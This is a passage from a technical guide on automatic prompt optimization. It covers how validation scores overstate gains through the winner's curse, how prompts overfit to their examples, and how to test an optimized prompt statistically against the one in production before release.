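Examples still help current models when a pattern is easier to show than to describe, or when the model has no time to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models infer the layout of a network from examples and name the item two steps away. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy when given 32 examples. A product that needs instant answers may face similar conditions.

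It is sensible to optimize the instructions first and then test whether demonstrations improve the score. DSPy's random search already scores the program without demonstrations, so the comparison requires no extra runs. If the scores are about equal, the version without demonstrations is the better choice because it is cheaper to run and contains no copied text. If demonstrations clearly raise the score, the team can remove them one at a time and keep only those whose removal lowers it.

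## Why the validation score overstates the gain

An optimizer returns the version of a prompt with the best validation score. That score is usually higher than the prompt will get on new examples, because it reflects some luck on the validation examples as well as the prompt's quality.

Suppose ten prompts would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a validation set of 50 questions, each prompt's score will typically be six or seven points above or below 70%. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 80% on average, although the prompt that earned it is no better than the other nine. On 50 new questions, that prompt will probably score around 70%.

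Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, point out that it can happen without model training. It arises whenever people use the same labeled examples to choose a prompt and to report how good it is.

The overstatement is the gain measured on the validation set minus the gain measured on the held-out set. It is safer to compare gains than raw scores, because one set may simply be easier than the other. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gives an example. Three GPT-5.5 agents judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and a GEPA-style search rewrote their prompts. Two of the rewritten versions tied on the 24 development examples, with 16 right, one more than the starting prompts:

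| Version | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| Rewrite starting with the skeptic's prompt | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Rewrite starting with the domain expert's prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% |

All three scores fell, which suggests that the held-out examples were harder. The gains are more informative. Both rewrites had gained 4.2 points on the development set, but on the held-out set one gained 5.8 and the other lost 2.5. Ji could not have predicted from the 24 scores which rewrite would gain and which would lose.

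The better rewrite was also the best of seven versions scored on the held-out set, so luck may have inflated its 5.8-point gain too. The gain was not statistically significant after correcting for seven comparisons, though it was similar, at 5.0 points, on a second set of 120 examples.

### How much gain luck alone can produce

Giummarra and colleagues use an approximation for the gain that an optimizer would report if no candidate were truly better than the starting prompt:

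expected false gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k).

Here n is the number of validation examples, k is the number of candidates scored on them, and σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the candidate's score minus the starting prompt's score. The first factor is the typical error in one candidate's measured gain. The second is roughly how many of these errors chance adds to the measured gain of the luckiest of the k candidates.

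In one run, SkillOpt wrote a skill for MATH-500 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. With σ = 0.24, n = 50 and k = 20, the formula gives

(0.24 / √50) × √(2 ln 20) ≈ 0.034 × 2.45 ≈ 0.083,

or 8.3 points. SkillOpt's validation gain was 6.0 points, less than the formula attributes to luck alone, and the held-out gain was 0.4.

The expected false gain depends much more on the number of validation examples than on the number of candidates. Four times as many examples would halve it to about 4.2 points, while ten times as many candidates would raise it only to about 11.

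The formula is only a rough guide because √(2 ln k) is too high unless k is very large. For 20 candidates, the exact figure is about 1.87 instead of 2.45, which lowers the estimate to 6.3 points. Giummarra and colleagues got almost the same answer from a simulation that centered the observed score differences on zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of 20 results. The median false gain was 6.2 points, and 5% of simulated runs exceeded 9.8. SkillOpt's 6.0 points were therefore about what a typical run would produce with no real improvement.

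Both calculations treat the candidates as independent, but rewrites of one prompt resemble each other, so there are fewer separate chances of a lucky score. The result is also a poor pass mark. Because it is an average, gains from luck alone will exceed it in about half of all runs, and a real improvement of two points will often fall short of it.

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two tasks with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives gains in points. GEPA's validation gains come from a combined score that also counts format and completed requests, so only their direction, not their size, can be compared with the last column.

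| Model | Task | Optimizer | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | GEPA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

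Three runs had the same validation gain of 6.0 points, but their held-out gains ranged from 0.4 to 5.6 points. After a correction for testing eight results at once, four held-out changes remained significant: GEPA's two gains on MATH-500 and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA.

The DeepSeek loss came from a single edit, which SkillOpt accepted because it raised the score on 100 validation questions by 0.8 points. The edit favored complete phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This helped on a few validation questions but made answers longer than the reference answers on many held-out ones.

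Luck is unlikely to explain all of the 15.6-point gain with Qwen, since the formula gives only 7.9 points for the same setup with DeepSeek. The baseline may explain part of it. SkillOpt measured its gain from a one-line starting skill, which scored 0.62 on the validation questions. The held-out comparison used a one-line prompt with no skill, which scored 0.82. The optimizer may have spent much of its run repairing damage done by its own starting skill. An earlier run of the whole experiment produced a different skill that lost only 0.3 points, so a single run is weak evidence about SkillOpt in general.

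### When some candidates really are better

If candidates truly differ in quality, the winner deserves part of its lead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how much of the lead is luck. Suppose that an optimizer writes K candidates in a round. Their true gains vary with standard deviation s, and scoring adds an error to each candidate with standard deviation e, which shrinks as the validation set grows. On a fresh validation set, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

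(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The fraction h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. The number κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If the candidates are all equally good, s and h² are zero and the expression reduces to the noise, e, multiplied by κ.

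For example, if s and e are both five points and there are four candidates, the overstatement averages 3.6 points. Four times as many validation examples would halve e and reduce the overstatement to about 1.2 points. It falls by more than half because the optimizer also becomes more likely to pick the candidate that is actually best.

An optimizer that keeps any rewrite with a higher score adds a further bias when most rewrites are harmful. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the measurement, it can score higher only when luck adds more than that, and in those cases luck adds about 1.5 standard errors on average. Harmful rewrites were common in Hu and Tang's experiments, where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did.

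Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before the first run of their main test. In each of 20 rounds, a model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters wrote up to four new versions of an instruction, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. The tasks were TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types, Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, and the GSM8K math problems. They compared validation sets of 16, 64 and 256 examples, with eight runs of each, and measured the results on 600 held-out examples. The failures shown to the rewriting model came from a separate pool, so the size of the validation set affected only the scoring.

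The final validation score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also led to better prompts on TREC, where the real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for the larger one. It brought no clear improvement on GSM8K.

Other hypotheses failed. Hu and Tang had expected 16 examples to make the Banking77 prompts worse, but the prompts ended only 0.6 points lower, which is within the noise, while their validation scores rose by 12.5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final prompts either.

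These loops scored every round on the same validation examples, and the errors accumulated. With 16 examples, the current prompt's score was inflated by about 8 points in the first three rounds and about 14 in the second half of the run. One possible remedy is to draw new examples each round. In one small trial, this doubled the number of accepted rewrites and lowered the real gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points, though three runs of each kind are too few to be conclusive. One possible reason for the lower gain is that a lucky score is hard to beat, which keeps out bad rewrites as well as good ones.

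### The same test on GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then tested two optimizers that companies can use today. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. Each figure below is an average of five runs. The GEPA results are from when it had scored 1,000 runs of the program. "Reported" means the gain on the validation set and "real" means the gain on the 600 held-out examples, both in points.

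| Optimizer | Task | Reported, 16 examples | Real, 16 examples | Reported, 256 examples | Real, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation examples, GEPA's validation score showed twice the real gain on TREC and a gain of almost 19 points on Banking77, where real accuracy barely changed. Agrawal and colleagues measured their published gains for GEPA on held-out examples, so this problem doesn't undermine those results.

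A larger validation set made GEPA's reported gain much more accurate but did not make its prompts better, probably because of the budget. Scoring a candidate on 256 examples takes 16 times as many runs as scoring it on 16, so GEPA could do only three to five reflections, compared with about 40 with 16 examples. It chose more reliably, but from far fewer candidates. The pattern held with a larger budget of 2,250 scored runs. The real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 examples, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256, while the reported gain with 16 examples was 45.0.

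MIPROv2 writes its instructions before it starts choosing among them, so it had nearly the same instructions to choose from with either size of validation set. With this optimizer, the larger set did lead to better prompts, and it roughly doubled the real gain on TREC. Sixteen examples were sometimes too few to separate the best candidates. In three of the ten runs with 16 examples, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 kept the starting prompt.

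The results most relevant to a company with a well-tuned prompt come from runs that started with GEPA's own best prompt. With 16 validation examples, the reported gain over that prompt was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

Hu and Tang's equation predicted how the overstatement would vary with the number of examples and candidates, but not its exact size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. The experiments also used small models and tasks with fixed scoring rules. An LLM judge whose verdicts vary between runs would add noise and probably increase the overstatement.

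A real gain can come from a tiny validation set and a noisy judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimizer chose prompts for a research agent using 24 validation tasks. On 500 test tasks covering 254 topics, none of which the optimizer had used, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the validation set, which the researchers attribute to selection under a noisy judge. They scored both sets the same way, so the test can't show whether the new prompt exploits the scoring.

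### Rules that fail when the data change

A prompt can also fit the source of its examples too closely. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem prompt distributional overfitting. Such a prompt may do well on held-out examples of the same kind but fail on inputs that are harder or slightly different, so more validation examples from the same source won't reveal the problem.

They blame the narrow rules that prompts collect during optimization. In a counting task, an instruction to list every item before giving the total applies to any input. An instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes appear. Fu and colleagues express the problem as

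inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope),

where a rule's scope runs from 0 to 1 and measures how relevant it is across the inputs the prompt should handle. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so the formula describes a goal and the optimizer never computes it. Their optimizer, TextReg, uses a language model to discard feedback that fits only a few examples. If an edit narrows the rules or lengthens the prompt by more than 20%, TextReg asks for a more general or more compact version.

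One study optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, while accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. Length was not the only cause, because another optimizer's prompts were shorter than TextReg's, at 131 tokens, but less accurate, at 43.9%.

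A team that compared two prompt optimizers, TextGrad and TextReg, on held-out puzzles about tracking three shuffled objects would have picked the one that did worse with seven objects. TextGrad scored higher on new three-object puzzles, 89.8% to 86.0%, but TextReg scored higher on the seven-object version, 64.1% to 57.7%, averaged over four models.

Part of that lead came from a change of model, because Fu and colleagues optimized the prompts with one model and ran them on others. When they used Llama-3-8B for both steps, TextReg's lead on the seven-object tracking puzzles was 3.2 points instead of 10.3. Its leads were also only one or two points on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where scores were close to the maximum. The effect may therefore be modest for current models, but a team can easily check for it by setting aside some examples that differ from the training data in a known way, such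 as requests from a later month or a new group of customers.

### Why many prompts generalize well

A prompt can be good even when its gain is badly overstated. On TREC, about 19 of GEPA's reported 39 points were real, and Melcer and colleagues found no overfitting even after ten passes over the same 30 questions. This is surprising at first, because there are so many possible prompts that a search through all of them could find one to fit almost any small set of examples.

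Optimizers search only a tiny part of that space. In a GEPA run, the validation scores can influence only which of a few dozen texts survive. Often even fewer choices matter. When Qwen3.5-4B improved its own one-sentence instruction, the first round of four candidates produced 90% to 112% of the final gain.

The rules are also in ordinary language, and many of them apply to every input. Giummarra and colleagues checked each held-out MATH-500 question on which GEPA's prompt changed DeepSeek's result. The prompt corrected 18 answers and made four correct ones wrong. In 12 of the 18 cases, the model had previously used up its output limit without giving an answer, and in the other six it had given the right value in the wrong form. Instructions to answer briefly and in a set form work as well on new questions as on old ones. By contrast, the skill that SkillOpt wrote for the same task included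 a fact about regular octahedra and another about one particular right triangle, which were apparently copied from training problems and are useless on most other questions.

Theorists have tried to turn these intuitions into guarantees. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a prompt's true error rate, calculated from its error rate on a sample. A standard bound for a single prompt p is

true error ≤ measured error + √[ (ln(1/P(p)) + ln(m/δ)) / (2m) ].

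Here m is the number of examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and P(p) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's text without using those examples. A short, natural prompt has a higher probability than a long or odd one, so the bound adds less to its measured error. Few prompts are that natural, so in effect the search had fewer chances to find one that scored well by luck.

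Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested bounds of this type on a task that detects hate speech. ln(1/P) was 17.4 for their prompt "Is this hate speech?" and 83.3 for a long prompt that listed the kinds of prejudice to look for. With 200 examples and a 10% chance that the bound fails, the formula above would add 25 percentage points to the short prompt's measured error and 48 to the long one's.

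Madras and colleagues' best bound, from a related formula, was 46.8%. The prompt's real error was 11.2%, and a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so they concede that the bound is not yet low enough to be useful. They also describe earlier work on image classification whose bounds came within a few percentage points of the true error, but with far more data. Searching for a low bound may still help in practice. The long prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, made fewer errors than the short one in training (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test set (14.1% against 11.2%), though the test difference could be due to chance.

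*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that if the examples greatly outnumber the prompt's tokens, performance on them must carry over to new data from the same source. Otherwise, it may not. Most generated prompts have too few examples for this guarantee, since a page of instructions has several hundred tokens and many validation sets have 100 examples or fewer. But the result covers the worst case, for any model and any data. The MATH-500 prompt that GEPA wrote for Qwen added about 1,250 tokens to each request and was chosen using only 100 validation examples, yet it raised held-out accuracy by 7.6 points.

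## Testing the chosen prompt against the one in use

A validation score includes some luck, and it usually measures the gain over the optimizer's starting prompt, which may be much weaker than the prompt in production. Before a release, a team should therefore compare the new prompt directly with the one in use, on examples that the optimizer never used. The test has six steps:

1. Freeze the new prompt, along with the model version, the settings, the metric and the rule for deciding.
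2. Run both prompts on the same held-out examples at the same time.
3. Repeat the runs to learn how often results change when the prompt doesn't.
4. Count the examples that the new prompt fixes and those that it breaks.
5. Check the categories where a failure would be costly.
6. Decide.

### Freezing the candidate

If someone reads the held-out failures and rewords even one sentence of the prompt to fix them, the result is a new candidate, and those examples are now part of its training set. If a team tests five finalists and releases the best, luck can again inflate the winner's score, which the test is meant to prevent. It is better to choose one finalist on the validation set and test only that one.

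A test result can be worthless if the optimizer has already seen the test examples. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, showed this on a task that asks whether a courtroom statement is hearsay. When they kept the 64 test examples away from the optimizer, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4%, a gain of three correct answers. When they gave the optimizer the same examples as feedback, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 95.3%, a gain of 17.

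A simple check for leaks is to search the new prompt for any eight-word sequence from the test examples. In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud found no such overlap in 16 of 19 prompts, and the overlaps in the other three were only stock phrases. The search misses paraphrases, so it can't replace denying the optimizer access to the test examples.

Even without leaks, the gain on held-out examples is usually smaller than the gain on validation examples. In 17 of those runs the optimizer returned an edited prompt, and accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the held-out ones. The optimizer also read the validation examples as feedback, which probably widened the gap.

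### Running both prompts at once

A saved score for the current prompt is not a safe baseline, because the service behind the model can change. Yang and Li ran the same prompt twice, 48 hours apart, on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its score fell from 0.87 to 0.65. The higher scores later returned, so the provider had apparently changed something. A team that tested the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Wednesday would have blamed the new prompt for the drop.

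Yang and Li also found that a commercial gateway, a service that forwards requests to various models, had switched to a different model without notice during an outage. Alternating requests between the two prompts spreads the effect of such changes evenly across both, and logging the model name returned with each response helps reveal the changes.

Results also vary between runs of the same prompt. Hu and Tang set their models to always choose the most probable next token, which should give the same answer each time. Even so, up to 0.7% of outcomes changed between runs on one task, and up to 9.8% on a set of math problems with long answers. Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following examples, and one outcome changed. In their main run on the same examples, ten outcomes differed between the starting prompt and the optimized one. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements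 They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), a preregistered study, runs its starting prompt twice to measure this variation.

Repeated runs can also make the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a comparison into two parts, which combine roughly as

variance of the measured gain = (D + P/K) / N.

N is the number of examples and K is the number of runs on each. P is the variance due to the model answering the same example differently on each run. D is the variance due to the choice of examples, because another sample might have favored the other prompt. More runs reduce only P, while more examples reduce both.

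On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if their scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing the scores problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models, not prompts, and the benefit of averaging depends on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. On another coding benchmark, P was larger than D at a high temperature but smaller at a low one. Tests of a product that runs at a low temperature will therefore gain more from extra examples than from extra runs.

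### Counting recoveries and regressions

A recovery is an example that the current prompt gets wrong and the new one gets right. A regression is the reverse. The gain is recoveries minus regressions, and churn is their sum.

A new prompt can change the outcome on many examples while barely changing the total number correct. On 49 held-out hearsay examples, Mitra and Mahmud's new prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected eight of the old prompt's errors but made nine new ones, so it got one fewer right overall. With GPT-4.1 Mini on the same task, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but the new prompt corrected seven errors on the held-out set and made six new ones, a net gain of one. In five of their nine combinations of task and model, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change.

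Consider an invented case. A bank tests a new prompt on 200 held-out customer requests. The current prompt gets 140 right and the new one 150, with 24 recoveries and 14 regressions. The gain is 5 points and the churn is 38 examples, or 19%. If c is the churn and d the gain, both as shares of the N examples, the standard error of the gain is

√[(c − d²) / N] = √[(0.19 − 0.0025) / 200] ≈ 0.031.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −1 to +11 points. The new prompt is probably better, but it could be slightly worse. If the bank had compared only the two totals, 140 and 150, the interval would have been wider, at about −4 to +14.

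*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing models, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for it. The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Ten requests from the same customer or about the same document carry less information than ten unrelated ones, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

Some of the 38 changes are noise. If a second run of the current prompt changes eight outcomes, perhaps a fifth of the 38 have nothing to do with the new wording. The bank can run the changed examples several more times under both prompts to see which differences persist. It should rerun the recoveries as well as the regressions, because if it reran only the regressions, some would disappear by chance and the new prompt would look better than it is.

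### How many examples the test needs

Turning the formula around gives the number of examples needed for a measured gain of d to have an interval that excludes zero:

N = 1.96² × (c − d²) / d².

With 15% churn and a gain of 3 points, this comes to about 640. But if the true gain is 3 points, about half of all tests will measure less than that and miss it. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% power) and raises the number to about 1,300.

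| Gain | 15% churn: interval excludes zero | 15% churn: 80% power | 30% churn: interval excludes zero | 30% churn: 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,440 | 2,940 | 2,880 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 640 | 1,300 | 1,280 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 230 | 460 | 460 | 930 |
| 10 points | 54 | 110 | 110 | 230 |

An optimizer that rewrites the whole prompt usually causes more churn than a one-line edit, so confirming its gains takes more examples. Mitra and Mahmud's test sets had only 30 to 66 examples per task. With 49 examples and 35% churn, as in the hearsay test, the interval extends about 16 points either way. Only the two largest of their nine results, gains of 24 and 26 points, are statistically significant on their own.

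Few teams have 1,300 labeled examples, but on some tasks they don't need that many labels. If the program sorts requests into categories, both prompts are right or both are wrong whenever they produce the same category, so the team can run both on 1,300 unlabeled requests and have people grade only those where the answers differ. This doesn't work for free text, where nearly every answer differs.

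A small test is still useful when the validation set was tiny. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the final one on 64 examples that the search had never used. This took 128 runs, a tenth as many as the search used to score candidates. In 151 searches with 16 validation examples each, the search's own estimate of its gain was typically off by 15.5 points and averaged 10.8 points too high. The estimate from the 64 unused examples was typically off by 5.7 points, with no average bias.

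An error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. The small audit set also loses its advantage when the validation set is large. With 256 validation examples, the search's own estimate was off by 4.7 points and the 64-example audit was off by 6.7.

### Checking the critical categories

The average result can improve while results on the most important requests get worse. Suppose 30 of the bank's 200 requests concern stolen cards, and these include five of the 14 regressions but only one recovery. Six changed outcomes are too few to prove that the new prompt handles stolen cards worse, but the possible harm is serious enough to reject the prompt or send it back for repair. The bank should name its critical categories before the test, because if it checks 20 categories, one is likely to look bad by chance.

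Finding no regressions in a small category proves little. If none of the 30 stolen-card requests regresses, the true regression rate could still be as high as about 10%, because, as a rule of thumb, zero failures in N independent examples rule out only rates above 3/N with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, the bank would need about 300 such requests, all without a regression. It can collect extra ones and score them separately so that they don't distort the average.

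Requirements that the metric doesn't score need a separate check. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* counts how many examples the new prompt causes to violate each unscored requirement and how many existing violations it fixes. In one arm of the study, a candidate prompt passes only if, for every requirement, it fixes at least as many violations as it introduces. The training and validation questions all have answers, so the study adds 50 unanswerable ones to test whether the model still admits when it can't answer.

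Weighing new violations against repairs makes sense for a formatting rule but less sense for privacy, because protecting one customer's data does not make up for leaking another's. *GRASP* (2026), a method for improving an agent's skills, requires more fixes than regressions and also sets a hard limit on regressions, which would be zero for a legal duty.

### Making the decision

The bank can reasonably release its new prompt without a statistically significant gain if the prompt costs no more to run, breaks nothing critical and is easy to withdraw. The best estimate is a gain of 5 points, and a loss of more than 1 point is unlikely. If the prompt adds a thousand tokens to every request, the bank might want stronger evidence.

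Sometimes the new prompt only needs to be about as good as the old one, for example because it is much shorter. The bank would then decide in advance the largest loss it could accept, say 2 points, and check that the whole interval lies above −2, as its interval of −1 to +11 does.

The bank should not keep adding examples until the interval excludes zero. Each extra check is another chance for a prompt that is no better than the current one to pass by luck, so such prompts would pass more than the intended 5% of the time. The bank can instead fix the number of examples in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

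### Acceptance rules inside the search

Optimizers face a similar decision many times per run, whenever they consider replacing the current prompt with a rewrite. The simplest rule is to keep the rewrite if it scores better. Researchers have proposed several stricter ones:

- **McNemar's test** looks only at the changed outcomes and asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as favorable. For the bank's 24 recoveries and 14 regressions the answer is 7%, so the prompt fails at the usual 5% level.
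- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best candidate on half of the examples and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half.
- **PACE** treats the comparison as a series of bets and accepts the rewrite once the winnings are large enough.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, for each changed outcome, bets half the current stake that the change is a recovery. A recovery multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a regression halves it. PACE accepts the rewrite if the stake reaches 20. If the rewrite is no better than the current prompt, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often anyone checks the results, which solves the bank's problem of repeated looks.

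However, PACE misses modest gains. The bank's results would leave the stake at 1.5²⁴ × 0.5¹⁴, or about 1.03, though a lucky early run of recoveries could have taken it past 20 along the way. More examples wouldn't help much, because a bet of half the stake grows in the long run only if more than 63% of the changed outcomes are recoveries. With 15% churn and a 3-point gain, recoveries make up 60% of the changes, so the stake tends to shrink even though the new prompt is better. A smaller bet would fix this, but PACE would then take longer to accept large gains.

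ZayxShawn tested PACE against a simple rule that keeps every better-scoring rewrite. The tests used small Qwen models that rewrote their own prompts, with 40 examples for scoring. In one experiment, no real improvement was available. The simple rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no gain on separate examples, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes. In another experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the search could remove. PACE accepted only that change, but with the 1.5-billion-parameter model both rules reached the same final accuracy. When the instruction was less harmful, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18.

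Hu and Tang first compared the rules on single decisions, using fresh examples, and then in whole search runs that reused the same examples in every round. The table gives the average held-out gain in points. The whole-run figures average four combinations of model and task, and the preregistered whole-run study did not include PACE.

| Rule | One decision, 16 examples | One decision, 128 examples | Whole run, 16 examples | Whole run, 64 examples |
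|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | −0.47 | +0.50 | +7.2 | +9.3 |
| McNemar, 5% level | +0.06 | +0.49 | +2.0 | +7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 | +5.6 | +8.6 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 | – | – |

With 16 examples, the stricter rules made better single decisions, mostly by rejecting nearly everything, but none of them beat the simple rule over whole runs. A strict test on 16 examples rejected many helpful early rewrites along with the bad ones, and lucky scores may have made even the simple rule stricter as a search went on. But on the math task with 64 examples, both stricter rules ended slightly ahead. The average gap between select-then-confirm and the simple rule could be due to chance.

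*SAGE* (2026) reports better results for a strict rule. The rule compares an agent's old and new skills example by example, weighs regressions more heavily than recoveries, and accepts an edit only if it passes a statistical test. It had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and fewer regressions in 19. It helped most where the simple rule had let in many regressions, so a strict rule may be most useful for searches whose edits often cause them.

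It makes sense to let the optimizer use its simple rule during a search, since a later round can undo a bad edit and rejecting a good one may prevent further progress. But a bad edit affects users once it is released, so the one prompt the optimizer returns should still get a strict test with fresh examples before release.

### When a cautious gate loses

Yang and Li's deployment gate chooses among the original prompt, a hand-written one and two optimized ones. It picks the prompt with the highest validation score, but prefers the simpler prompt if two scores are within 0.007 of each other. It also rejects any optimized prompt that fails a paired test of whether it is at least about as good as the original. The gate needs no extra runs because it reuses existing validation scores, but any chance errors in those scores also affect its choice.

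In seven trials the gate made the best possible choice five times, and it avoided both of the optimized prompts that had collapsed to near the minimum score. In a larger comparison of 77 groups, choosing the prompt with the highest validation score won in 47 groups and the gate won in 37, with some groups counted for both. The gate lost mainly by returning to the original prompt when an optimized one was better, and 15 of its 20 losses were on creative writing. Yang and Li had expected the LLM judges on these tasks to be erratic, but their scores were fairly stable, so the risk the gate was meant to guard against seldom arose.

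### A generated prompt as one candidate at Spotify

Spotify uses a language model to write short profiles of its users' tastes in music, podcasts and audiobooks. Users can read these profiles, and other systems use them for recommendations. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes optimizing the prompt that generates them with DSPy's MIPROv2 and BootstrapFewShot. The new prompt averaged 80.2% across the paper's quality metrics. It was about 2,000 tokens long, a third the length of the best hand-written prompt.

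Fazelnia and colleagues treated this prompt as a candidate and based the decision on a much broader evaluation. Seven LLM judges separately rate a profile's factuality, safety and other qualities. About 50 stress scenarios cover problems such as hidden instructions in a user's note, or a request that contradicts what the user listens to. Further tests measure whether the profiles help other systems, including one that ranks search results over 10,000 sessions. Another test checks whether a user's own profile predicts their future listening better than another user's profile.

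These tests can reveal problems that the optimizer's single score could hide. Factuality and relevance were almost unrelated across profiles, so an average can rise while one of them falls. Shortening a prompt can also lead to invalid outputs. When Spotify used a separate tool to compress its instructions to 1,803 tokens, only 73% of the outputs were valid. Fazelnia and colleagues don't report whether the DSPy prompt was released, or how the hand-written prompt scored on the same average.

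Offline tests also can't measure how users will respond. An unrelated prompt optimizer, also called *SAGE* (2026), subjects its candidates to clinical review and automated safety checks, then tests up to three of them on live users alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours. The team promotes the candidate with the largest gain in users returning the next day, or keeps the current prompt if none does better. The winner's curse applies here too, so a second live test of the winner alone would give a more reliable estimate of its gain.

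## What a reviewer can learn by reading the prompt

A generated prompt can pass every test and still contain a sentence that its owners would not have approved. Developers disagree about whether someone should check for such sentences. Some treat the prompt like the machine code that a compiler produces, which programmers run and test but seldom read. Others want a person to read every line before release.

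### Two views of the generated prompt

The case for relying on tests follows from how DSPy divides the work, which its creators sum up as "Program, don't prompt". Khattab and colleagues drew the idea from neural networks, where engineers choose a structure and let training find the weights. On this view, the developer's work is the task description, the examples and the metric. To fix a bad prompt, the developer corrects one of those and compiles again, because the next compile would overwrite a hand edit.

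Breunig (2025), who works with the Overture Maps Foundation, told a conference audience in *Why Applications & Pipelines Should Use DSPy* that they needed to worry only about how well the final prompts perform, not about the prompts themselves. Each new model usually needs a different prompt, so a careful reading of one version is soon out of date. He also doubts that long hand-written prompts are readable. In a prompt that OpenAI had published for a coding benchmark, he found that only 1% of the text stated the task and 32% concerned formatting. GEPA's developers likewise argue that nobody should adjust a prompt of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens by "vibes".

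*Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt* (Husain, 2024) takes the opposite view. Husain intercepted the requests that several frameworks sent to models on their users' behalf. One prompt contained a typo and focused so heavily on finding faults that he doubted anyone had tested it. Another program asked a model for five ideas in five separate calls and got the same idea, word for word, three times. A test of the final answer could easily have missed that waste.

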